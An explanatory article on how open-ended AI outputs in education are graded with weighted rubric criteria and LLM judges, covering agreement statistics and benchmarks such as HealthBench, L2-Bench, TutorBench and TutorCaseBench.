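# Grading open-ended AI outputs in education with weighted expert consensus criteria

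## Rubrics, weights and the measurement of agreement

Teachers and publishers now use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to plan lessons, write exercises, comment on essays and tutor students. Judging how well a model does this work is harder than judging its arithmetic, because nobody can write an answer key for a lesson plan. A common solution is to write a rubric, a statement of the qualities a good response should have, and have people or another language model check each response against it. Rubrics come from the classroom, where teachers have long used them to mark essays and projects. The statistics for checking whether graders agree come largely from psychology and medicine.

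### A request with no answer key

*Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical request. A teacher has a 250-word text on the use of AI in music and wants help planning a 45-minute lesson around it. The students are teenagers at level B1, which is lower intermediate on the Common European Framework of Reference, a six-step scale of language proficiency.

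Two lesson plans could both work in a classroom and share hardly a sentence. One might open with a song, teach some vocabulary and then turn to the text, while another might start with an argument about whether a machine can compose and leave the reading for later. A grader would therefore learn very little from matching a response word for word against a model answer. Some responses are still plainly worse than others. A plan that needs 90 minutes does not fit the lesson, and one that leaves out the text does not do what the teacher wanted. A grader can check features like these without first settling on a single right lesson.

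### One overall mark or many small ones

With a holistic rubric, the rater gives the whole response a single mark. *Scoring Rubric Development* (Moskal and Leydens, 2000) includes an example from mathematics. Dena lists 3.41, 3.42 and so on up to 3.49, and says these are all the numbers between 3.4 and 3.5. Nakisha says there are more. Students must decide who is right and explain why. An answer is "proficient" if it picks Nakisha and makes clear that more numbers lie between the two values, "partially proficient" if it picks Nakisha but implies that there are only finitely many, and "not proficient" if it picks Dena.

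An analytic rubric splits the judgement into criteria, each stating what a response should contain or avoid, and the rater gives a separate verdict on each. For the music lesson, one criterion might concern the timings and another the use of the text. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), which describes a software framework for grading with language models, makes analytic rubrics the default for three reasons. Separate verdicts reduce the halo effect, in which a good impression of one quality raises the marks for others. They also let researchers measure agreement on each criterion and find the problematic ones. Finally, they let a developer see which requirement a response failed, which is not possible from a single mark.

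Moskal and Leydens warn that a rater using a list may look for the listed traits instead of interpreting the performance. For example, a lesson plan can have every recommended part and still be incoherent.

A rubric also needs a rule for combining the verdicts on separate criteria. Many rubrics give each criterion a weight, which is the number of points a response gains by meeting it. A negative criterion describes a fault, such as offensive content, and subtracts points if the response has that fault. Suppose a complete 45-minute plan earns 10 points, use of the text 8 and realistic timings 6. A response that meets every criterion except realistic timings gets 18 of the 24 available points, or 75%. *L2-Bench* (Edgell, Kennedy and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for AI in language education from Oxford University Press, scores responses this way.

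### Scales and yes-or-no verdicts

A criterion can be scored on a multi-point scale, such as 1 to 5, or marked as met or not met. Many specialists in educational assessment use "rubric" only for instruments that describe several levels of quality, and call a list of yes-or-no items a checklist. AI researchers generally use "rubric" for both.

Edgell and colleagues chose met/not-met criteria because it is hard to get raters, human or machine, to agree on the difference between a 3 and a 4. They also expect yes-or-no verdicts to be faster and more consistent. Results from Rao and Callison-Burch partly fit that view. They had a language model grade 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria and compared its verdicts with reference labels. On factual accuracy, the only yes-or-no criterion, the model matched the label 87% of the time. On the four criteria with ordered scales, including helpfulness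 and naturalness, it matched exactly in only 38% to 58% of cases, but was within one step in 85% to 93%.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. The test had only one yes-or-no criterion, so the gap may reflect the subject (facts are easier to check than helpfulness) more than the format. A grader is also more likely to pick the right label by chance when there are only two. After a correction for chance, agreement was higher for naturalness (0.72) than for factual accuracy (0.64), although the statistic for naturalness gave partial credit for near misses. A yes-or-no verdict also loses information, since a plan that runs three minutes over may fail the same timing criterion as one that runs an hour over.

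### Automatic graders

An automatic grader, often called an LLM judge, is a language model that gives the verdicts. With an analytic rubric, it usually judges one criterion at a time. For each criterion, software sends the model the original request, the response and the criterion, and the model returns "met" or "not met". In Autorubric, the model must also add a short explanation and may reply that it cannot assess the criterion. The software then adds up the weights. Edgell and colleagues also send the model a reference answer, an expert-approved response that serves as a guide.

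Automatic graders are attractive because they can produce verdicts at scale. In one of their tests, Rao and Callison-Burch collected 5,586 verdicts, which would be tedious work for human experts. But automatic graders have known faults, including a bias toward long responses and toward responses from models of their own family, so their verdicts need the same checks as a person's.

### Reliability and validity

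Assessments need to be checked for both reliability and validity, which people often confuse. Moskal and Leydens define reliability as the consistency of scores. On a reliable assessment, a student gets the same mark regardless of who marks the work or when. Scores may vary because raters apply their own standards, or because a rater is tired, in a different mood or aware of whose paper it is. Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the interpretation of a score. If a school interprets a score as a measure of skill in designing lessons, that skill is the construct, and the score is valid to the extent that there is good reason to think it reflects that skill.

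A score can be reliable without being valid. If the teacher's criteria for the question about Dena and Nakisha rewarded spelling and sentence structure, two careful raters would find the same mistakes and give the same marks, this week or next. But those marks wouldn't measure how well students understand decimals. Similarly, raters can easily apply the lesson plan criterion "Gives a duration for every activity" consistently, but it doesn't measure whether the teenagers would learn anything.

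However, Tavakol and Dennick (2011), in *Making sense of Cronbach's alpha*, state the standard view that an instrument cannot be valid unless it is reliable. If a plan's mark depends mostly on who read it, the mark is weak evidence of the plan's quality. Reliability is therefore worth measuring, but it is not sufficient, and Rao and Callison-Burch concede that consistency cannot establish construct validity.

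### How to measure agreement

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of judgements on which two raters give the same verdict:

raw agreement = (both say "met" + both say "not met") ÷ all judgements

Vanbelle, Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give a hypothetical case in which two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart traces as normal or abnormal. They agree that 6 traces are abnormal and 11 are normal, and they differ on the other 3, so raw agreement is 17 out of 20, or 85%. The same numbers could describe two graders applying one criterion to 20 lesson plans, with "met" in place of "abnormal".

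Some of that agreement would occur even if both obstetricians had classified at random. Cohen's kappa, the usual correction for two raters, estimates how much from each rater's own habits. The first obstetrician calls 30% of traces abnormal and the second 45%. If each kept to those rates but dealt out the labels blindly, both would say "abnormal" on 0.30 × 0.45 of the traces and "normal" on 0.70 × 0.55, which adds up to 52%. Then:

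kappa = (raw agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.85 − 0.52) ÷ 0.48, or 0.69. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to grasp through disagreement. The obstetricians disagreed on 15% of traces, compared with the 48% expected by chance, so they disagreed about 31% as often as they would have with random labelling.

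Correcting for chance can make agreement look much weaker. When Rao and Callison-Burch had two automatic graders check research reports against 931 expert-written criteria, the graders agreed on 78.5% of verdicts. Kappa was only 0.53, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 54% agreement. Kappa also depends on how many responses pass. When nearly all of them pass, kappa can be low even if raw agreement is high.

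Cohen's kappa measures agreement between two raters who have both judged every item. In large studies, there are usually dozens of raters, and each rates only some of the responses. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of raters, even when some ratings are missing. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also account for the type of scale, so that on a numerical scale, ratings of 4 and 5 count as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 5. *K-Alpha Calculator* (Marzi, Balzano and Marchiori, 2024) repeats the thresholds suggested by Klaus Krippendorff, who invented the measure: 0.80 or more is satisfactory, 0.67 to 0.79 supports only tentative conclusions, and anything lower is poor.

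Cronbach's alpha has a confusingly similar name and a different use. It measures internal consistency, how far the items in a test rise and fall together:

Cronbach's alpha = k ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − sum of the item variances ÷ variance of the total scores)

Here k is the number of items, and variance measures how widely scores spread. If the items are unrelated, the variance of the totals equals the sum of the item variances, and alpha is 0. If people or responses that do well on one item tend to do well on the rest, the totals spread much more widely and alpha rises towards 1.

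Tavakol and Dennick point out that alpha rises with test length, so a long test can have a high alpha even when its items cover several different things. They suggest that if alpha is above 0.90, some items may be redundant because they repeat the same question in different words.

### Two raters, one point apart

Researchers sometimes treat raters as the items and calculate Cronbach's alpha across them, but alpha doesn't detect a constant difference between raters. For example, if two raters mark five lesson plans out of 6 and rater B always gives one point less than rater A, alpha is the same as if they had given identical scores.

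| Lesson plan | Rater A | Rater B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 |

The raters put the plans in the same order, and the correlation between their marks is a perfect 1. Cronbach's alpha is also 1, because each rater's marks have a variance of 2 and the totals have a variance of 8, which gives 2 × (1 − 4 ÷ 8) = 1. But the raters never give the same mark, so raw agreement is 0% and Cohen's kappa, which in its basic form treats every mismatch alike, is −0.19. *How to assess and compare inter-rater reliability, agreement and correlation of ratings* (Stolarova, Wolf and colleagues, 2014) criticises studies of children's vocabulary for inferring agreement between parents and teachers from correlations, which cannot show it.

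Krippendorff's alpha, in the version for numerical marks, is 0.80. It is this high even though the two raters never give the same mark, because a gap of one point is small beside marks that run from 1 to 6. Alpha would be lower if the plans were more even in quality. If rater A gave 4, 4, 4, 3 and 3, and rater B again gave one point less each time, the correlation would still be perfect, but alpha would drop to 0.08. The value alone would not explain the drop because, as *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* notes, alpha does not separate a systematic difference between raters from random error.

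A steady difference of this kind is called rater severity, and it occurs among real experts. In *ChatGPT-generated rehabilitation programs in sports physiotherapy*, two specialists each gave 20 marks to programs written by ChatGPT. Their marks were identical 13 times and within a point of each other 19 times, but one specialist marked 0.40 points higher on average. The study was small, and each specialist's 20 marks covered only five cases.

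How much severity matters depends on what the marks are for. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* notes that a constant difference between raters of attractiveness does little harm when researchers only want to rank faces, but a lot when they select faces above a fixed score. The same applies to the lesson plans. Both raters would pick plan 1 as the best, but if a plan needs 4 points to pass, rater A passes three plans and rater B passes two, so whether plan 3 reaches a classroom depends on who marked it.

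There are three competing views on how to grade open-ended AI output in education. Supporters of weighted consensus criteria list what practitioners expect of any response that calls for a given skill, then add up the points. Others think criteria should be written for the learners and aims of one teaching situation. A third group prefers to have experts compare whole responses side by side instead of scoring them against a list. The dispute comes down to whether practitioners agree on what a good response contains, whether the choice of weights makes much difference, whether people and models apply criteria consistently, and whether a high score means better teaching.

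## The case for adding up weighted consensus criteria

Most experienced teachers can tell a good lesson plan from a poor one, but few have written down everything they look for. Two colleagues may therefore judge the same plan by different standards without noticing. Supporters of weighted consensus criteria want experts to agree on written standards before grading begins. Readers can then see what earns credit and dispute individual criteria. Developers can use the same criteria for hundreds of requests, have a language model check them at little cost, and find out which skills the model being tested lacks. The approach came to language education from medicine.

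### HealthBench

In May 2025, OpenAI released HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 conversations about health, some with members of the public and some with health professionals. Each conversation ends with a message from the user, and the model under test writes the reply. In *ClinConsensus*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) compare HealthBench with their own benchmark of Chinese medical cases. They report that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench, with a median of 11 per conversation.

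The physicians tailored most of these criteria to a single conversation, but 34 of them, the consensus criteria, are reused in every conversation that calls for the same behaviour. Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action*, give the example of an emergency, where the reply should send the user to urgent care clearly and early. OpenAI put the 3,671 conversations with at least one positive consensus criterion into a subset called HealthBench Consensus.

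Public descriptions of how physicians validated these criteria give little detail. In a chart of results, OpenAI labels the subset "Validated by 2+ Physicians". That is a minimum number, not a rate, so it would fit a criterion accepted by two of two physicians or by two of ten. Physicians also agreed on labels for the conversations themselves, such as whether the user had left out information the model would need. These labels are useful because a criterion that covers many conversations needs a rule for which ones it applies to.

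Experts can agree that a criterion belongs on the list and still disagree about which responses meet it. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that physicians who applied the consensus criteria to responses disagreed on 22.5% of cases.

### How the points add up

Every HealthBench criterion has a weight between −10 and +10. In an example from the documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the test that anyone can run, a 45-year-old woman with diabetes is about to start insulin and is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. A reply earns 5 points for explaining why doctors prescribe insulin, 7 for telling her how to monitor herself safely, 6 for addressing her fear of needles and 4 for sending her to her doctor about the dose. It loses 8 points for inventing clinical information and 2 for an overly complex explanation.

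The composite score is the sum of the weights of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights:

composite score = sum of weights of criteria met ÷ sum of positive weights

The reply in the example meets all four positive criteria and neither negative one, so it scores 22 ÷ 22, or 100%. If it had also made up a medical fact, it would have scored 14 ÷ 22, or 64%. A reply gains no points for avoiding a fault, because negative weights do not count towards the maximum.

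Ravichandran and colleagues, who used HealthBench to test their own company's medical assistant, give a harsher example. A clinician writes that a patient with haemophilia is bleeding into a joint and has falling blood pressure. The reply can earn 10 points for telling the clinician in the first sentence or two to call for help, 7 for recommending fluids and 8 for giving a specific dose of clotting factor. It loses 10 if it fails to direct the clinician to emergency help. The assistant recommended fluids but gave no dose of clotting factor and did not mention calling for help, so it scored 7 − 10 = −3 out of 25, or −12%.

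The reply lost points twice for that one omission, since it missed the 10 points on offer and also took the penalty. Perhaps the physicians wanted a mistake this dangerous to count for 20 points. But a reader who saw only the first criterion's weight of 10 would underestimate how much the mistake lowers the score.

Implementations also treat negative scores differently. Ravichandran and colleagues set any score below zero to zero, while Inspect Evals keeps negative scores and limits only the final average to between 0 and 100%. If the assistant scored 80% on a second conversation, its average would be 40% under the first rule and 34% under the second.

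OpenAI tags each criterion with the quality it concerns, so developers can calculate a separate score for each quality. About 39% of the criteria concern completeness, 33% accuracy and 16% awareness of context, and the rest concern communication or following instructions. In Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, an outside expert, Shah, called physician-written criteria "a very good way to do such evaluations" and found the breakdown of errors by theme very informative.

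A drawback of addition is that a response can make up for a serious gap with several small successes. For this reason, Zheng and colleagues give a response no credit until it meets 10 of a case's 30 equally weighted criteria. From there its score rises in equal steps to 100%. A response that meets 9 criteria scores 0% instead of the 30% it would get by simple counting, and one that meets 12 scores 14% instead of 40%.

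They chose 10 because physicians who answered 285 of the cases themselves met 10.2 criteria on average, about a third of a list that other physicians had written. Similarly, physicians who wrote replies without AI scored 13% on HealthBench. This is probably because an expert list collects everything worth including, while a doctor's own reply covers only the main points. A model that scores 60% on such a list is not necessarily worse than a professional, so the scores work better for comparing models than as pass marks.

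### From teaching frameworks to consensus criteria

Edgell and colleagues studied medical benchmarks before they turned to education, and L2-Bench has much the same structure as HealthBench. The main difference is that L2-Bench takes its shared criteria from a map of the skills that language teaching requires.

L2-Bench is meant to measure skill in "second language learning experience design". The phrase is clumsy, but it is broad enough to include materials writers, test writers and teacher trainers along with classroom teachers. The benchmark's team compared five established frameworks, including the Common European Framework and the British Council's framework for teachers' professional development, and looked for abilities that several of them share. They favoured abilities that require more than looking something up, because they expected factual questions to distinguish poorly between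 models.

This gave the team 12 competencies, which they divided into 31 sub-competencies. "Give feedback", for instance, has five: find errors and their likely causes, decide which ones matter most, offer explanations or hints, suggest practice, and mention something the learner did well. The team wrote between one and ten consensus criteria for each sub-competency, 72 in all.

| Competency | Sub-competencies | Consensus criteria | Example, paraphrased, with its weight |
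|---|---|---|---|
| Plan a course | 3 | 9 | Returns to learning goals from earlier units (+6) |
| Plan a lesson | 2 | 12 | Explains how to set up and manage each activity (+9) |
| Plan an activity | 6 | 9 | Gives learners more support in the early stages (+6) |
| Manage activities in class | 2 | 2 | Groups learners on some principle (+5) |
| Present a language point | 1 | 8 | Explains the point clearly (+10) |
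| Act as a conversation partner | 2 | 5 | Takes account of what the learner said earlier (+6) |
| Evaluate a performance | 1 | 3 | Applies the mark key accurately (+10) |
| Give feedback | 5 | 6 | Estimates the likely causes of an error (+5) |
| Track progress | 2 | 3 | Draws conclusions about progress from the data (+10) |
| Manage social and emotional aspects | 2 | 7 | Shows understanding and empathy (+7) |
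| Create assessments | 3 | 6 | Chooses types of task that suit the learning goal (+10) |
| Support teachers' development | 2 | 2 | Suits the teacher's experience and qualifications (+10) |

The team drafted sample tasks before finishing this map and tried to state what a competent response to each would contain. When this was difficult, the cause was often a vague or incomplete definition, which they then revised. They also had to add abilities that are assumed in frameworks for human teachers, such as taking turns and encouraging the learner in a practice conversation.

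### Three layers in one rubric

The team tags each task with the sub-competencies it calls for, and the task's rubric includes the consensus criteria for those sub-competencies. If a task involves diagnosing a learner's errors, its rubric includes the criterion about likely causes, whether the learner is a child in Brazil or an engineer in Japan.

Nine universal criteria also apply across the whole benchmark. Five are positive, such as suitability for the learner's age, and four are negative, such as a breach of data privacy. Their weights depend on the context.

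Task criteria cover what is particular to one request. For example, a consensus criterion might require that activities give students practice in the lesson's target language, while a task criterion would specify that language.

A rubric with only general criteria would score vague responses too highly. Zheng and colleagues found that 11 models met 60.2% of the criteria that recur across cases, such as those on disclaimers and general communication, but only 38.8% of the criteria about a particular case's clinical content. The gap appeared in every model.

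The request for a 45-minute lesson on AI and music shows how the layers fit together. Its two task criteria are a complete 45-minute plan (+10) and activities that use the teacher's text (+8). Five consensus criteria for lesson planning follow:

- a recognised sequence of activities (+5)
- activities that build towards the learning goal (+6)
- a structure that suits these students (+8)
- realistic timings (+6)
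- activities likely to engage the students (+8)

The universal criteria in the printed example are language at the right level (+2), suitability for the learners' other characteristics (+5) and suitability for the learning context (+10). A perfect response would earn 68 points, and one that fails only on timings would earn 62, or 91%, compared with 75% in the simplified version with three criteria.

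The printed rubric departs from the team's own rules in two ways. It includes only five of the sub-competency's ten consensus criteria, perhaps to save space. Its last universal criterion also has the weight for a fully specified context, although Edgell and colleagues describe this task's context as partial, which would make the weight +5. Neither discrepancy would change the score for the timing mistake by more than about three percentage points, but both show how easy it is to make mistakes in a system with this many parts.

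### Counting a fault once

If two criteria describe the same quality, a response gains or loses points for it twice. The L2-Bench team therefore requires task criteria to be independent of the consensus and universal criteria. They also fixed those two sets first, partly because people who write criteria tend to revise them once they start grading answers, a problem known as criteria drift.

The rule works well for the two task criteria in the music lesson, using the text and setting realistic timings, because a plan can meet either one without the other. But criteria still overlap within and between the other two layers. A plan that is far too hard for B1 students could fail three of them: the criterion on structure, which mentions the students' level; the one on engagement, which mentions difficulty; and the universal criterion on language level. These are worth 18 of the 68 points, so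 the plan could lose 26% of the total for a single misjudgement.

Some overlap between criteria is probably unavoidable, since a lesson at the wrong level fails in several ways. But the overlap means that a criterion's weight can understate how much the underlying quality affects the score.

### Who writes the items and who agrees on them

L2-Bench has 1,000 public tasks, too many for a small team to comfortably write by hand, so people and language models share the work. Experts in language teaching write sample tasks and instructions for models from Anthropic's Claude family, which then draft new tasks along with task criteria and reference answers. Experts review and change the drafts, and the models generate new versions in response. A different expert approves the result before publication.

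The team works in batches of at most 144 tasks, 12 per competency, so that comments on one batch can improve the next. To vary the tasks, they use a list of 33 features of teaching situations, including class size, lesson length, the teacher's experience and whether the students have internet access.

In their earlier methods paper, Edgell and colleagues explain that a reference answer should earn the maximum score on its rubric. Writing the answer therefore also tests the criteria. If an expert cannot write one response that meets them all, two of them may conflict. Using the same answer later to guide the grader is riskier because, as the team acknowledges, many teaching problems have no objective solution. A grader that treats the reference answer as the objective solution could mark down a good lesson for differing from the expert's.

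Edgell and colleagues use "consensus criteria" specifically for criteria that apply to every task with the same sub-competency, so the term describes where a criterion applies more than how anyone agreed on it. They write that all three layers came, to some extent, from expert consensus, and they mention internal review and pilot studies. But they do not state how many experts took part, how many had to agree or what happened when they disagreed.

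The origin of the points is equally unclear. The team's guide defines +10 as essential, +5 as important but not central and +2 as nice to have, while negative weights depend on the severity of the fault. Edgell and colleagues do not say who applied the guide, or why instructions for running the activities in a lesson plan are worth 9 points and realistic timings 6.

The 221 practitioners who later rated the benchmark do not fill this gap, because they rated how adequate each task's criteria were as a set. Their ratings are some evidence that the lists are sensible, but not that the practitioners would have chosen the same criteria or points. Zheng and colleagues give more detail about their medical cases, reporting the seniority of the 141 physicians who built them and that a physician other than the case's author reviewed each one. But a reviewer's approval of a finished list is weaker evidence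 of consensus than a group independently agreeing on its contents.

Supporters of the method see this as a flaw in the documentation rather than in the method itself. A team could ask a panel to accept or reject each criterion and propose weights independently, then publish the results. Until L2-Bench reports a similar process, its consensus criteria are best understood as the considered judgement of a specialist team at a publisher, which later received general approval from practitioners.

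### Scoring one response

L2-Bench's automatic grader judges one criterion at a time, using the reference answer as a guide, though its prompt allows for other valid approaches. The prompt leaves out the criterion's weight and the other criteria, which should limit the halo effect. The software calculates the composite score using HealthBench's formula.

The following rubric is illustrative. The positive criteria and their weights come from L2-Bench's list for lesson planning, and the penalty is L2-Bench's universal criterion on cultural sensitivity for responses addressed to a teacher. The selection of criteria and the response being graded are invented. The response is a well-organised lesson plan that doesn't state its assumptions about the class, and its opening activity has teenagers discuss dating in a community where families would object.

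| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows a suitable sequence of activities | +5 | Yes | 5 |
| Activities build knowledge and skills for the learning goal | +6 | Yes | 6 |
| Identifies missing information and states its assumptions | +4 | No | 0 |
| Has a clear structure that suits the students | +8 | Yes | 8 |
| Explains how to set up and manage each activity | +9 | Yes | 9 |
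| Is not appropriate for cultural sensitivities | −5 | Yes | −5 |

The positive weights add up to 32. The response earns 28 points for the criteria it meets and loses 5 for the last row, a negative criterion where "Yes" lowers the score. Its score is therefore (28 − 5) ÷ 32, or 71.9%. If the teacher replaced the opening activity, the score would rise to 87.5%. If the plan also stated its assumptions, the score would reach 100%.

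Many other combinations of faults would give a score in the low seventies, so the teacher needs the verdict on each criterion to know what to change.

### From one response to a benchmark score

Each model answers every task three times, and the team averages the scores over all 1,000 tasks. Each task counts equally, however many points its rubric has, so the same number of points can make up a larger share of the score in one task than in another. In another of L2-Bench's tasks, a learner asks why they panic when they have to speak English. The rubric has 40 positive points, and explaining why speaking anxiety occurs earns 8 of them, or 20% of the task's score. In the music lesson, an 8-point criterion accounts for only 12%.

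A weight ranks a criterion only against others in the same rubric, so 8 points in one task are not worth the same as 8 points in another. This is reasonable if every request deserves equal attention. Adding up all the points earned in the benchmark and dividing by the total available would give longer rubrics more influence, even though a rubric may be longer only because its writers had more to say about lesson plans than about anxiety.

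### The advantages of a shared list

Writing good criteria takes a lot of expert time. Zheng and colleagues estimate that a physician took 8 to 16 hours to write each of their medical cases, with its 30 criteria, and that review took another 2 to 4 hours. About 42% of their criteria appear in only one case. L2-Bench still needs new task criteria for every request, but its 72 consensus criteria supply much of each rubric. Improving one of these consensus criteria improves every task that uses it.

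Grading is also much cheaper with a model than with people. Edgell and colleagues allowed practitioners about 10 minutes to apply a rubric to one response. At that rate, one person would need 4,500 hours to grade the 27,000 responses in the study of nine AI models. The team estimates that automatic grading costs about $0.003 per task, or $81 for the whole study. That figure looks low, because a typical task in their tests of graders had about 18 criteria and the software sends each one separately. If $0.003 is the price of grading one criterion, the total would be nearer $1,500, which is still far less than 4,500 hours of expert work would cost.

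Low costs make it practical to test every new model, and Oxford University Press intends to do so. Edgell and colleagues state on the benchmark's website that the publisher will use L2-Bench to check the language models in its own products. For that purpose, a breakdown by skill is more useful than a single ranking. A consensus criterion recurs across tasks, so a developer can find out how often a model explains the likely cause of an error.

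Separate verdicts also let anyone who disagrees with the weights change them and recalculate every score without grading anything again. For example, a school whose lessons always start late might want realistic timings to count for 10 points instead of 6. With a single overall mark, a grader would have to reread every response to make that change.

The list of criteria is public, so readers can find mistakes in it. For a model that acts as a conversation partner, one criterion is "Responds in real time (not too delayed)", worth 8 points, but a grader who sees only the text cannot tell how long the reply took. Another, weighted −7, is "Does not include teacher explanations or rationales for its response". If the grader applies it as written, a chatbot that keeps the conversation going without lecturing the learner meets the criterion and loses 7 points, which is presumably the opposite of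 what was intended.

These errors can substantially lower a good reply's score. The sub-competency has two other criteria, worth 6 points each. A good reply that meets both could score (6 + 6 − 7) ÷ 20, or 25%, on this part of the rubric if the grader also rejects the criterion on timing. Edgell and colleagues report that models did relatively badly as conversation partners, and errors like these might be part of the reason.

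Other criteria are too broad for a yes-or-no verdict. For a response that evaluates a teacher's lesson, a single 10-point criterion covers seven topics, from classroom management to the use of materials. If the response discusses six of them, the grader has to award either all 10 points or none. The team could fix this by splitting the criterion, without changing the rest of the benchmark. A teacher who grades by overall impression may have equally odd standards, but nobody else can inspect or correct them.

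It is less certain whether a list written for one setting will work in another. Edgell and colleagues think other subjects could copy their method but would need their own criteria. A geography teacher who moves a class from recognising map symbols to reading a map alone plans much like a language teacher who moves from presenting grammar to free practice. But many of L2-Bench's detailed criteria depend on theories of how people learn a second language, which have no equivalent in geography. The frameworks behind the list also come from Europe, and Edgell and colleagues expect some criteria would need to change even within language teaching, to suit other languages and educational cultures.

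## The case for criteria tied to one teaching situation

Critics of shared criteria agree that experts should write down what they want from a response, but object to applying the same criteria to many different students. A hint helps a student who is stuck, but it takes the work away from one who was about to solve the problem alone. Zhang, Ross and colleagues, in *When Help is Unhelpful*, argue that the value of a teaching action depends on how well it fits the situation, and that most tutoring benchmarks ignore this fit. Some, for instance, always reward guiding the student, and others always penalise revealing the answer.

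Neagu, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Scaffolding in LLM Tutors*, compared four sets of criteria for AI tutors. All four reward the same five kinds of temporary support, which teachers call scaffolding: withholding the answer, addressing the student's particular mistake, asking guiding questions, giving minimal hints and keeping to the topic. Neagu and colleagues then analysed more than 9,000 chats, some from tutoring benchmarks and some from chatbots used by real students. The real students often ignored the guiding questions and steered the chat towards their own goals. For example, a student who wants to check one formula before an exam has little use for a guided discussion.

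This doesn't prove that the students were right, since some probably just wanted the answer, and chat logs don't show what students learned. But a tutor can meet all five criteria and still misjudge what the student wanted.

The same objection applies to L2-Bench's consensus criteria. One of them gives an activity 6 points for offering learners more support in the early stages, which suits a class learning new material but not one that has already mastered it. L2-Bench also has task criteria, but three other benchmarks tie their grading much more closely to the particular teaching situation.

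### TutorBench: new criteria for every task

*TutorBench* (Srinivasa, Che and colleagues, 2025), from the data company Scale AI, also adds up weighted criteria, but experts write a separate rubric for each task. Its 1,490 samples cover six subjects at high-school level, including physics, statistics and computer science. In each sample, a model must answer a student's follow-up question, assess a student's solution or give a hint. More than half include an image, such as a photo of handwritten work.

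The experts who wrote the criteria have at least a bachelor's degree in the subject and have worked as tutors or in the field. They wrote an ideal response first and then the criteria, as Siegel (2025) explains in *TutorBench*, an article for Scale's website. Each criterion has to make sense on its own and must not overlap with the others, and together they should cover everything a good response needs. Each rubric has between 3 and 39 criteria, and the rubrics contain 15,220 in total.

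A critical criterion is worth 5 points and any other criterion 1. Some serious faults, such as revealing the answer when the task was to give a hint, subtract 5 points. The composite score uses the same formula as HealthBench. Most criteria are critical. In a subset of 2,475, the team counted 1,900 with a weight of 5 or −5. The other 575 accounted for about 6% of the points that could be gained or lost, so giving a criterion the lower weight nearly leaves it out of the score.

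Srinivasa and colleagues print an example in which a student is stuck while working out the mean and standard deviation of a class's weekly study hours. Three criteria appear with it:

- explains that the square root of the variance gives the standard deviation in the original units (+5)
- uses clear formatting or structure (+1)
- reveals the final answer, 2.74 (−5)

The model's reply includes a question about whether the student's sum covers the groups who study for 9 and 12 hours, and it adds the formula for the variance but leaves out the square root. If the grader accepts its numbered steps as clear structure, the reply scores 1 out of 6 on these criteria, or 17%. That seems harsh, because the task was to give a hint towards the next step, and a student whose mean is still wrong doesn't need the square root yet. Even a criterion written for a single task can fail to match what the student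 needs at that moment.

### TutorBench's grader and its scores

The automatic grader is Claude Sonnet 4. To check it, three experts judged each of the 2,475 criteria from 250 samples. Agreement averaged 0.75 between experts and was 0.78 between the grader and the experts.

These figures appear to be raw agreement. If about half of all verdicts were "met", which would fit the models' scores, chance alone would produce agreement of 0.50. Kappa would then be about 0.50 between experts and 0.56 between the grader and the experts. The grader therefore agrees with the experts about as well as another expert would, but the experts did not agree very well with each other.

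The team also compared the grader with the experts' majority verdict on the critical criteria. They used the F1 score, which falls when a grader wrongly passes or fails a response. The grader scored 0.82, while the best individual expert scored 0.91. The comparison probably favors the experts, since each expert's own verdict helped form the majority.

In the original results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.65% and GPT-5 second with 55.33%. Siegel reverses the two scores, but they are so close that this hardly matters. On the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *TutorBench*, Muse Spark now leads with 68.55%, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 56.62%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now third, ahead of the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro at 52.99%. The latest date in the list of models is March 2026, so the newest models are missing.

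Scale Labs takes the 55.7% to mean that the best model of 2025 failed nearly half of the essential tutoring criteria. But the team kept a sample only if at least three of five leading models scored below 50% on it, so models would presumably score higher on a random selection of students' questions.

The team also tested ChatGPT's study mode, which OpenAI designed to promote deeper learning, and it scored 46.94%, well below GPT-5. Study mode often explains part of a problem and then asks the student a question, whereas TutorBench grades a single reply. Srinivasa and colleagues accept that their test doesn't suit partial replies, but they found that study mode's complete replies also met fewer criteria, and in one case it approved a wrong solution. Still, a tutor that waits for the student's answer loses points for everything it has not yet said, and writing the criteria for one task does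 not solve that problem.

### TutorCaseBench: one good approach is enough

When a student refuses to work, a tutor might offer an easier task, a choice of tasks or a short break. Few tutors would do all three at once, but a rubric that adds up points for each gives full marks only to a response that includes all three. *TutorCaseBench* (2026), which concerns students with learning and behavioural difficulties, instead counts a response as successful if it meets any one of its criteria. The benchmark's team worried that requiring several could favour broad, abstract responses over ones that apply a single approach well.

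The criteria come from published case studies. Language models, mostly from Google's Gemini family, read 300 papers and extracted what each student did and which interventions helped. The models then wrote short dialogues that end with the student refusing, withdrawing or becoming upset, and turned the successful interventions into criteria. Rubrics for the tutor's next reply average 2.9 criteria, and those for a plan covering several weeks average 2.45.

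The best model, Claude Opus 4.7, succeeded in 55.8% of 1,560 cases. Like the other ten models, it did better on immediate replies (67.0%) than on long-term plans (43.3%). Llama 4 Maverick came last with 31.7%. About half of its immediate replies contained the phrase "take a deep breath", while no phrase of that length appeared in more than 9% of the replies from the three strongest models. This is some evidence that the benchmark penalises stock responses, as intended.

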